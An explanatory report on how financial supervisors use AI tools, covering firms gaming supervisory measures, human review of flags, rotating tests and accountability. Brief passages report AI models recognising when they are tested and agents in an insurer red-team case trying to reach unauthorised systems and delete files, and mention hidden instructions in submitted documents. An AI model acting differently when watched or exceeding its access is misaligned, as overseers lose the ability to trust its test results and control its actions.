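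The unexpected financial crisis doesn't seem to explain why the models underestimated risk, because estimates for loans under the old rules didn't have the same bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The underestimates were largest where banks had the most to gain from them, for instance at banks that were short of capital.

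Behn and colleagues don't regard these low estimates as outright fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, the loan's estimated probability of default did not change significantly. The problem was worse for new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The incentives seem to have affected how well the models worked, without anyone going back to lower the estimates for existing loans.

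Choosing the best result from several tests could produce a bias of this kind. Suppose the invented lender's developers build 20 versions of a model, each with a true refusal gap of 25 points, and measure each on a new sample, with a typical error of about three points. Each version has about a 5% chance of measuring below the 20-point limit, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The developers could then choose that version in good faith. A supervisor could catch this by testing the chosen version on fresh data, where its gap would probably be close to 25 points.

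Any supervisory tool that relies on figures from the firms themselves, as many outcome-monitoring tools do, should be biased in the same direction as the German banks' estimates, though probably not by the same amount. The German banks knew the exact formula and saved money immediately when their estimates were lower, while a firm that looks good to a supervisory tool may gain only by avoiding a visit. Supervisors had examined and approved the German banks' models, and the banks had to validate them every year, but these checks did not prevent the bias.

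Interest rates predicted defaults better than the reported probabilities did. A bank can lower its estimate of default risk at no cost, but it loses income if it cuts the interest rate to make a loan look safe. Supervisors should therefore prefer inputs that a firm would lose money by faking, such as prices and repayments, over the firm's own assessments. The bias was also weaker for borrowers with an outside credit rating, possibly because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with it. Only 0.1% of borrowers had such a rating, so this evidence is weak.

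### Companies that write for machines

Firms adapt their wording as well as their numbers. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The paper examined whether companies whose reports had more machine readers wrote differently.

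In 2011, the researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial text, which software could use to score a report's tone. The main test compared companies' use of these words with their use of a different set, which older dictionaries meant for human readers classed as negative. After the list came out, companies with many machine readers avoided the words on it in particular, whereas a general shift to a more cheerful tone should have reduced both sets. In the version published in 2023, Cao and colleagues added the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, as a second event, and it also supported the conclusion that companies were writing for the machines. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and at those with less to fear from lawsuits.

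This evidence comes mostly from investors' software, and a list of words is a crude tool. An LLM that reads whole sentences won't be misled by a synonym for "loss". But companies adapted to the newer technology too, and a bank that uses the same LLM as its supervisor can check how a draft is likely to come across before submitting it. The result therefore applies most directly to tools that read for tone or general impression, such as the application for board minutes, and less to a tool that checks whether a required clause is present. The finding about lawsuits is encouraging because it suggests that the threat of penalties for misleading documents restrains this behaviour.

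Some of the adaptation is useful. Companies also made their reports easier for software to process, and supervisors would welcome the same from banks.

### Danielsson's case against relying on AI, and for building it

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and several co-authors argue that AI will make this kind of adaptation much worse. In the 2026 lecture slides, Danielsson calls the rulebook for individual banks an unusually good target for AI because it is known and relatively fixed. A bank's AI might find borrowing that the rules don't count as borrowing, or adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing its risk. Both could be legal. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, add that criminals and hostile states need to find only one weakness, while the authorities have to guard the whole system.

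They also argue that AI performs poorly in crises because each one is different from the last. After a crisis, authorities guard against a repeat, so the next one tends to start where nobody is monitoring and there are few data to learn from. Before 2008, much of the relevant data did not exist, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of what did. People come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times, so they may rely on it most in a crisis, when it has the least relevant data.

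This argument is persuasive for tools meant to warn of a crisis, such as the ECB's Delphi. It matters less for routine faults, like those of the hypothetical lender, which appear in the data every year. People also struggle with unprecedented crises, and Danielsson and Uthemann claim only that AI has no inherent advantage over people.

The argument about similar behaviour rests on a game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024). When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to hold on or to sell and withdraw its money. Holding is usually best if the others hold, but if they sell, the last to do so may go bankrupt. AI lets banks decide faster, and banks that get their AI from the same few vendors are more likely to decide alike. Small shocks would then fade sooner, but a large one could turn into a crisis within minutes or hours instead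 of days or weeks.

Supervising banks one at a time can miss the risk that many suffer severe losses at once. Suppose each of 40 banks has a 5% chance of a severe loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that ten or more banks suffer one in the same year is about one in 50,000. If all 40 hold the same positions for the same reasons, the chance rises to 5%, although no single bank has become riskier. A supervisory tool could add to this risk, because banks that tune their models to the same test may end up with the same remaining weakness.

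The timing is less clear. Danielsson says bank treasuries, which manage liquidity, are already among the largest users of AI in banks. But the ECB's Machado did not name treasury work among the three main areas of deployment, and many of the systems in those areas could not start a run. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects AI agents to work mostly under human supervision in the near term, and argues that the risk depends less on how intelligent the systems are than on how they are distributed, connected and governed. Neither Gong's model nor Danielsson and Uthemann's has been fully tested against real markets.

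Despite their doubts about AI, Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to develop their own. In a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (September 2025), they argue that authorities that rely on people reading periodic reports will lose control of firms that use AI. They want supervisors, not IT departments, to lead the development. They also propose that several authorities train a joint model by sharing only the model's internal values, without pooling confidential data, and that central banks set up emergency lending that starts automatically. Direct links would let an authority's AI query a bank's AI about how it would respond to a shock.

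The case for acting is good, but some of the remedies are open to objection. Emergency lending with fixed triggers would give firms another known rule to optimise against, although the proposal includes safeguards such as collateral. The direct links would help only if the bank's AI reacted to a real shock the same way it had responded when questioned. Authorities that buy from the same vendors as the firms may end up with the same blind spots. Danielsson now acknowledges this, and names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception. Authorities have a clearer advantage in data, because they can compare confidential figures from different banks, which no single bank can do.

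Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that fines and lost bonuses do not deter an AI. That is true, but they still matter to the managers who choose the AI and decide what it should maximise. The invented lender could program its software to count a future fine as a cost. Tying the fine to the harm itself is harder, but if the fine depends on being flagged, the software will learn to avoid being flagged without reducing the harm.

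### Misleading documents and models that recognise tests

Firms may also try to influence a tool directly. Project AISE is meant to guard against hidden instructions, and the BIS Innovation Hub warns that someone could also manipulate which passages a tool retrieves. Supervisors should treat every submission as coming from an interested party. They can have staff read a random sample of the originals, and they should ensure that no document can change a tool's instructions or its access to other files.

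Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, which makes them harder to oversee. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Anthropic has looked for this awareness of tests in audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that internal signs linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

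These tests did not involve banking. A conventional scoring model gives the same answer to the same inputs whoever sends them, so the problem arises mainly when a lender uses an LLM or an agent to assess applications. Good results on made-up applications are then weaker evidence than they seem. The supervisor could compare them with the system's past decisions about real customers, which it made when no supervisor was testing it. If the system refuses 30% of recent arrivals in the test but refused 60% of similar people last month, the test results are unreliable.

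### How much to tell firms

Firms can't follow rules they don't know, so a supervisor creates problems if it keeps a tool's criteria secret to stop firms from adapting to it. A lender that gets a flag without a reason can't fix its model or show that the flag was wrong. Secrecy may also favour large banks, which can afford to hire former supervisors, and it stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the tool.

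The supervisor can instead publish what it requires and withhold some details of how it checks. It could tell lenders not to refuse recent arrivals more often than other equally reliable borrowers, explain how it measures this, and require them to test for it. It would not have to reveal which applications it will use in its checks, which month's decisions it will ask for, or the exact score that triggers a visit. Firms will learn some of this anyway from seeing who gets visited, so a supervisor shouldn't rely on a tool that works only while its criteria stay secret.

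In the German study, banks exploited a published formula, yet Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules could work better. These findings are compatible because the damage came from letting banks supply the key input and giving them a lot of discretion over it. The bias was much stronger where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs. A public measure is safer when the supervisor calculates it from raw records, but firms can still exploit it. The older Basel rules put loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed charge, and critics objected that this encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in each group.

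### Rotating tests and unannounced checks

No supervisor is known to have published a trial of rotating its AI tests or running them unannounced, so the case for both rests mainly on reasoning.

Rotating tests is the better answer to tuning. Suppose a supervisor has 20 tests for lending models, each of which finds a different fault, and time to run five a year. If it always runs the same five, lenders will learn to pass them, and it will never find the other 15 faults. If it draws five at random each year, it has a 25% chance of finding any given fault within a year and a 76% chance within five years. This works even if lenders know all 20 tests, because they can be sure of passing only if their models pass all of them.

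The drawback is that a fault would last four years on average before the right test came up, and the invented lender would wrongly refuse 4,000 people in that time. Results from different years would also be hard to compare. A supervisor should therefore run the tests for the most harmful faults every year, with new data each time, and rotate the rest.

Unannounced checks work better against misreporting and against a lender that swaps in a different model for the test. A supervisor could demand last month's application files by the next day, which leaves little time to alter them. Suppose a lender gains €2 million a year by misreporting and would lose €20 million if caught. If a check detects misreporting 60% of the time, a lender that cares only about money will be deterred once the yearly chance of a check exceeds about 17% (2 / (20 × 0.6)). If lenders learned to hide misreporting so well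 that a check caught it only 20% of the time, the yearly chance of a check would have to exceed 50%. Unannounced checks do little about tuning, because a lender that has tuned its model to the measure uses that model every day.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can respond to each detection by redesigning its harmful conduct, so that the regulator has to detect it again. In the model, better monitoring below a certain level of investment produces more detections and more work but doesn't reduce harm. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more before the firm gives up. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that repeated, slightly different breaches by the same firms are a warning sign. In that case, more flags won't help unless staff have time to deal with them and the penalties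 exceed the cost of another redesign.

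## Human review and accountability

Most authorities rely on the staff who follow up a tool's flags to catch its mistakes too, which is why the ECB and the American regulators stress that people make the decisions. How well this works depends on the reviewers' working conditions. A reviewer who has two minutes per case, reads only the tool's own summary and needs a manager's signature to disagree will rarely catch a mistake. They are likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

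The evidence on human review comes from doctors, civil servants and volunteers in experiments. No published study appears to have tested staff who review flags at a financial supervisor, let alone staff who review flags about a firm's AI model.

### Four tests of human review

Human review is effective if the reviewer can recognise the tool's mistakes and correct them. That requires:

- time to examine each case
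- competence to judge both the case and the tool
- information that does not come from the tool
- authority to overrule it

The last three resemble the expertise, independence and standing that the Federal Reserve's guidance calls for in the people who check a bank's models. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the Act will similarly require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither text specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

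A review can fail because a single condition is missing. Suppose a tool flags the invented lender for its gap in refusal rates, and an LLM adds a note that lower incomes probably explain the gap. An expert examiner with a whole day for the case could still close it wrongly if they had only the note to read. With the application files, the examiner could compare recent arrivals with other applicants on equal incomes and see that the gap remains.

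Reviewers' authority to overrule a tool depends partly on the paperwork involved. If agreeing with the tool takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page memo, busy staff will agree. They also know that they will be blamed for overruling a correct flag but can point to the software if they follow a wrong one. A supervisory authority can reduce this pressure by asking for the same short written reason for either decision.

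*State of SupTech 2025*, a report on supervisors' use of technology, found that 54% of authorities lack the capability to assess AI tools. General training is unlikely to be enough, because an examiner may know lending well and still not realise that a search tool can miss a crucial passage. In OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, which covers governments in general, 32 of 36 countries reported training programmes for AI in government, but only 13 offered training on using it in public services. Representatives of three private-sector organisations told GAO they were worried that inexperienced supervisory staff might burden firms with unwarranted examinations.

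### The hours that review takes

The tool in the earlier example raised 5,425 flags, of which 450 were right. If a first look to decide whether a flag deserves a full follow-up takes 30 minutes, checking them all takes about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. An authority that has only 900 hours can give each flag about ten minutes.

A financial supervisor that cannot carefully review every flag its AI tools raise would usually do better to review fewer of them well than to rush through them all. Either approach leaves some breaches unexamined, but after a rushed review nobody can tell which cases were examined carefully.

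Even careful reviewers make mistakes in both directions. If they uphold 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the false alarms, the results look like this:

| | Tool alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases treated as breaches | 5,425 | 858 |
| Real breaches among them | 450 | 360 |
| Precision | 8% | 42% |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |

The review is well worth having because it avoids full investigations of thousands of innocent cases. But it lowers recall, since reviewers dismiss 90 real breaches, and it cannot catch the 50 breaches that the tool never flagged. Perfect reviewers would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 90%. An assurance that a person checks every flag therefore covers only false alarms, and the supervisor still has to look for missed breaches in a random sample of unflagged cases.

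The rate of 80% may be optimistic for a queue in which eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people doing a laboratory version of baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The size of the effect may differ for case files, because reading them is slower and more deliberate than scanning images. Reviewers may trust the tool too much, but they may also start to dismiss every flag after a morning of false alarms.

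### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The usual starting point is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They registered their method in advance and searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. They found 106 such experiments, with 370 separate results.

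On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewer of flags does. Results were better in tasks that involved creating content.

Two of the experiments show why. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Apparently, people who were good at the task could tell when to ignore the AI, while those who were bad at it overruled the AI when it was right. MIT Sloan also includes tasks where people outperform AI in its list of those where combining the two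 is most likely to succeed.

An authority shouldn't assume that its examiners are in the position of the bird experts. They may know a bank they have supervised for ten years much better than any tool does, but be worse than software at spotting an odd pattern in a million trades. The only way to find out is to score the tool alone, the staff alone and the two together on the same cases. Most of the experiments predate the wide use of LLMs, so their averages are out of date, and the comparison they made is more useful to an authority than their results.

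A more hopeful reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), attributes part of the poor result to the design of the experiments. In most of them, participants were never told whether their answers were right. Teams did relatively better in the experiments that provided this feedback. Explanations from the AI seemed to help only when participants also got feedback, presumably because they could then learn when to believe the explanations.

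Staff who review an AI tool's flags may wait a year for inspectors to confirm or reject one, and if they dismiss a real breach, they may never find out. An authority could give reviewers faster feedback by mixing old cases with known answers into their queue and telling them each month how they did on those cases.

The most encouraging results come from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, based on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that contained both were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and machines made systematically different errors. The researchers combined separate diagnoses from people and models rather than having people review a machine's answer.

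That is a good argument for having staff record their own view before they see the tool's score, at least in a sample of cases. This takes longer than a quick check, and inspectors' errors may overlap with an LLM's more than doctors' errors do. Overlap is an obvious concern when the inspectors wrote the files used to train a classifier.

Evidence on officials is scarcer and runs against the usual warnings about deference to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow a prediction more closely when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The last experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually wary. The result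 also doesn't show that the civil servants were careful, since they may have trusted both sources too much.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can justify buying a flawed tool because a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

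Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve the plan.

Supervisors have good reasons to keep people in charge anyway. An examiner may know that a bank's figures jumped because it bought a competitor, which no anomaly detector could infer from the returns. Firms also need an official they can question who is able to change course. The FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, takes a similar position on firms, where institutions and individuals should keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

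These reasons don't answer Green, because an official can be accountable for a decision and still be unable to tell that it is wrong. The bird experiment shows that Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong as a general rule. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but few authorities could meet it today. Public approval in advance is harder to defend for a document search tool, and it could reveal too much to firms about a ranking tool. A national audit office could examine the evidence in confidence instead.

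### Oversight that does not scale

The FSB draft distinguishes several forms of oversight. A human in the loop approves every decision. A human on the loop steps in only periodically or when something looks wrong, for example when the AI's reported confidence is low. A human in command sets the limits within which an autonomous system works. The draft also covers kill switches and ways for customers to contest an outcome.

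For AI agents, only the lightest forms of human review may be practical. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. An agent that takes 300 steps, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake. Spending a minute reading each step would take a reviewer five hours per task. The FSB therefore accepts that another AI agent may sometimes have to help monitor the first, which brings back the problem of shared errors.

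Yet in its final October guidance, the FSB asks for more human oversight in higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like people. In one of its case studies, testers tried to manipulate AI agents at a large life insurer. The agents tried to access unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

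Triggers are a sensible compromise if people review the right things. The Asian Banker describes a bank where an AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. The agent contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though other measures may have helped. The team approves a limited number of rules, which it can test on past data, instead of millions of payments. An authority could likewise approve the criteria its tool uses to rank firms and review only a sample of the individual flags.

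### Checking the reviewers

The FSB draft suggests, among other ways to check whether oversight works, investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the tool is. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches every mistake still has a 36% chance of approving 20 cases in a row. If only 8% of a tool's flags are correct, a reviewer who upholds half of them is far too trusting.

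A supervisor could get a clearer answer by adding 50 confirmed breaches and 50 confirmed false alarms to the queue without marking them. If reviewers upheld 40 of the breaches and five of the false alarms, their success rates would roughly match those assumed in the table above. If they upheld 48 of the breaches and 45 of the false alarms, their review would add almost nothing.

Other advice in the draft would suit authorities just as well, including monitoring by staff who did not help build the system, a record of who is responsible at each stage, and incentives that reward the quality of a review. An authority that judges its examiners by the number of flags they clear per week rewards quantity instead.

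### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Firms had rights against their supervisors before any of these tools existed. Before the ECB adopts a supervisory decision, it must generally let the bank comment, and the decision must state the facts and legal reasons behind it. The bank can ask an Administrative Board of Review to re-examine the decision and can also challenge it in the EU's courts. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA to give reasons in its formal notices. The FCA must generally disclose the evidence it relied on and material that might undermine its case, and the firm can take the dispute to an independent tribunal. In the United States, a 1994 law requires each federal banking agency to run an internal appeal process for important supervisory determinations, such as examination ratings.

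Under these rules, a supervisor can't justify a penalty just by saying that a model flagged the firm. To act against the invented lender, it would have to present the refusal rates, the test applications and the repayment records. An unexplained LLM score matters much less if inspectors gather that evidence themselves. But if they copy an LLM's summary into the decision, they will have trouble defending the decision when the lender asks where a statement came from.

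But the rights apply to decisions, and a flag usually isn't a decision. A firm may never learn that a tool prompted its inspection. Flagging can therefore be unfair in a way that no single appeal would reveal. If 100 lenders committed the same breach and a tool flagged only the 20 that were foreign-owned, inspectors could find good evidence against all 20. Each of those 20 would rightly lose its appeal, while the other 80 continued as before. Only someone who can see the flags for all the firms could detect the pattern, which in practice means the authority's own validators or an outside auditor.

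### Who pays for a supervisor's mistake

A firm harmed by a faulty supervisory tool will seldom get compensation. The FCA is immune from claims for damages over its regulatory work unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. The EU's treaties allow claims against the ECB, but the courts require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the claimant. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the government was not liable for how federal regulators had supervised a failing savings institution, because their actions involved policy judgements.

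The Basel Committee calls for this protection in its Core Principles. Without it, supervisors would fear a lawsuit over every intervention and act too late. However, the protection was designed for human judgement under pressure, and it also removes one incentive to test software properly.

Regulators have, by contrast, challenged firms over their use of AI and other automated systems. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against a large bank whose automated fraud detection system had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts, according to GAO. The OCC has issued banks 17 formal demands for attention to AI-related problems since the 2020 fiscal year. The NCUA wrote to one credit union about a program that instantly approved loans without checking incomes.

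### What authorities ask of firms and of themselves

Authorities have written far more about firms' AI than about their own. The 12 practices in the FSB's consultation are for financial institutions of all types. The consultation mentions supervisors as bodies that firms might share information with, not as users of AI. The FSB encourages boards and senior managers to consult the practices but doesn't intend them as an international standard. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says they are likely to influence supervision anyway, so supervisors may soon assess firms against practices that nobody applies to supervisors' own AI. According to TechNode Global, Singapore's AI risk management toolkit, developed with help from a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, is also for financial institutions.

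The main exception is an International Monetary Fund paper, *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a way of managing AI projects that is tailored to supervisors, covering their particular risks and how each project fits the authority's strategy. Authorities are not required to follow its advice.

| | Main demands on firms | Main rules for the authority's own tools |
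|---|---|---|
| EU | Human oversight and other duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, once the rules apply | Hearings and reasons for formal decisions; financial supervision as such is not on the AI Act's high-risk list |
| US | Guidance on listing, validating and monitoring models, with no enforceable standard | Agencies' own technology policies, public inventories, and extra safeguards for uses classed as high-impact |
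| UK | Five principles of model risk management for banks that use their own capital models | Reasons, disclosure and a tribunal for formal decisions |

In the EU, the hypothetical lender's scoring model is therefore a high-risk system, but the tool that determines whether supervisors inspect the lender probably isn't.

In the United States, the standards for supervisors' own AI differ less from those for banks than they appear to. All the regulators told GAO that their existing technology policies, including those on model risk management, also cover their own AI. The guidance for banks is also not enforceable, so a supervisor that held itself to the same standard would have few binding obligations.

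Regulators' AI tools differ from banks' mainly in who checks them. Examiners visit a bank and ask to see its validation reports, but for regulators' own tools, GAO could mostly report only what officials had said. When the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023, it found that most had no comprehensive policies on AI. GAO reported that only some regulators had written, or were writing, policies specific to their own use of AI.

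Institutions tend to rate their own systems as low risk. In a review of seven large banks from 2019 to 2023, the OCC found that some had given their AI models low risk ratings, and so evaluated them less often and governed them more loosely. The Federal Reserve has classified none of its own AI uses as high-impact. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, a use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The Federal Reserve can reasonably argue that none of its tools meets that definition, though the banks presumably also had reasons for their low ratings.

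An authority can have its tools validated without a new law by appointing validators who had no part in choosing them. Internal auditors can then check that the validation was rigorous without repeating it, which is how the Federal Reserve describes the auditors' role at banks. A small authority may have no one who understands the tool and wasn't involved in choosing it. Two small authorities could validate each other's tools if their laws allow them to share the data.

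### Should supervisors meet the standards they impose?

The main argument for holding supervisors' AI tools to the same standards as firms' AI is that supervisors have power over firms. A bank can replace a vendor's model it dislikes, but not its supervisor. A supervisor's classifier trained on biased inspection files also goes wrong for the same reason as a lender's model trained on biased data. A supervisor that can't produce a validation report for its own tool will also find it awkward to criticise a bank for lacking one.

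The usual reply is that a supervisory tool only ranks cases, while a firm's model decides them. The invented lender's software rejects people automatically, whereas the supervisor's software moves a lender up a list, after which a person investigates and the lender can respond. European and American rules both allow for this distinction. The AI Act's high-risk category excludes some systems that only prepare an assessment, and the American definition depends on whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.

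The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with a version of this argument. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores that lenders used to judge applicants, and it argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling protects individuals under data protection law and doesn't cover a bank on a supervisor's list. But the reasoning carries over, because it depends on how heavily people rely on the score in practice.

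Supervisors may rely completely on a tool's ranking for firms near the bottom of the list. Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 lenders and can visit 100 a year. One lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year, but the tool ranks it 600th. Nobody investigates the lender, and no official ever decides to leave it alone, so there is no letter, statement of reasons or decision to appeal. The lender is unlikely to complain. The applicants might, but they don't know that the list exists.

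The reply is right that a flagged firm doesn't need a full explanation of its ranking, as long as inspectors collect their own evidence and the firm can contest it. But it is wrong about accuracy. The ranking needs as much testing as an important model at a bank, because it is the last step for 900 of the 1,000 lenders. Under the Federal Reserve's criteria for banks, a model's importance depends on its purpose and how much the organisation's decisions depend on its output. A tool that draws up the visiting list would score highly on both, unlike one that searches old examination files.

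The remaining objection, cost, is weaker for supervisors than for the firms they oversee. A large bank may have to validate hundreds of models, while the Federal Reserve's supervision division listed 21 AI uses in 2025. Only a few of those help decide which banks get a closer look.
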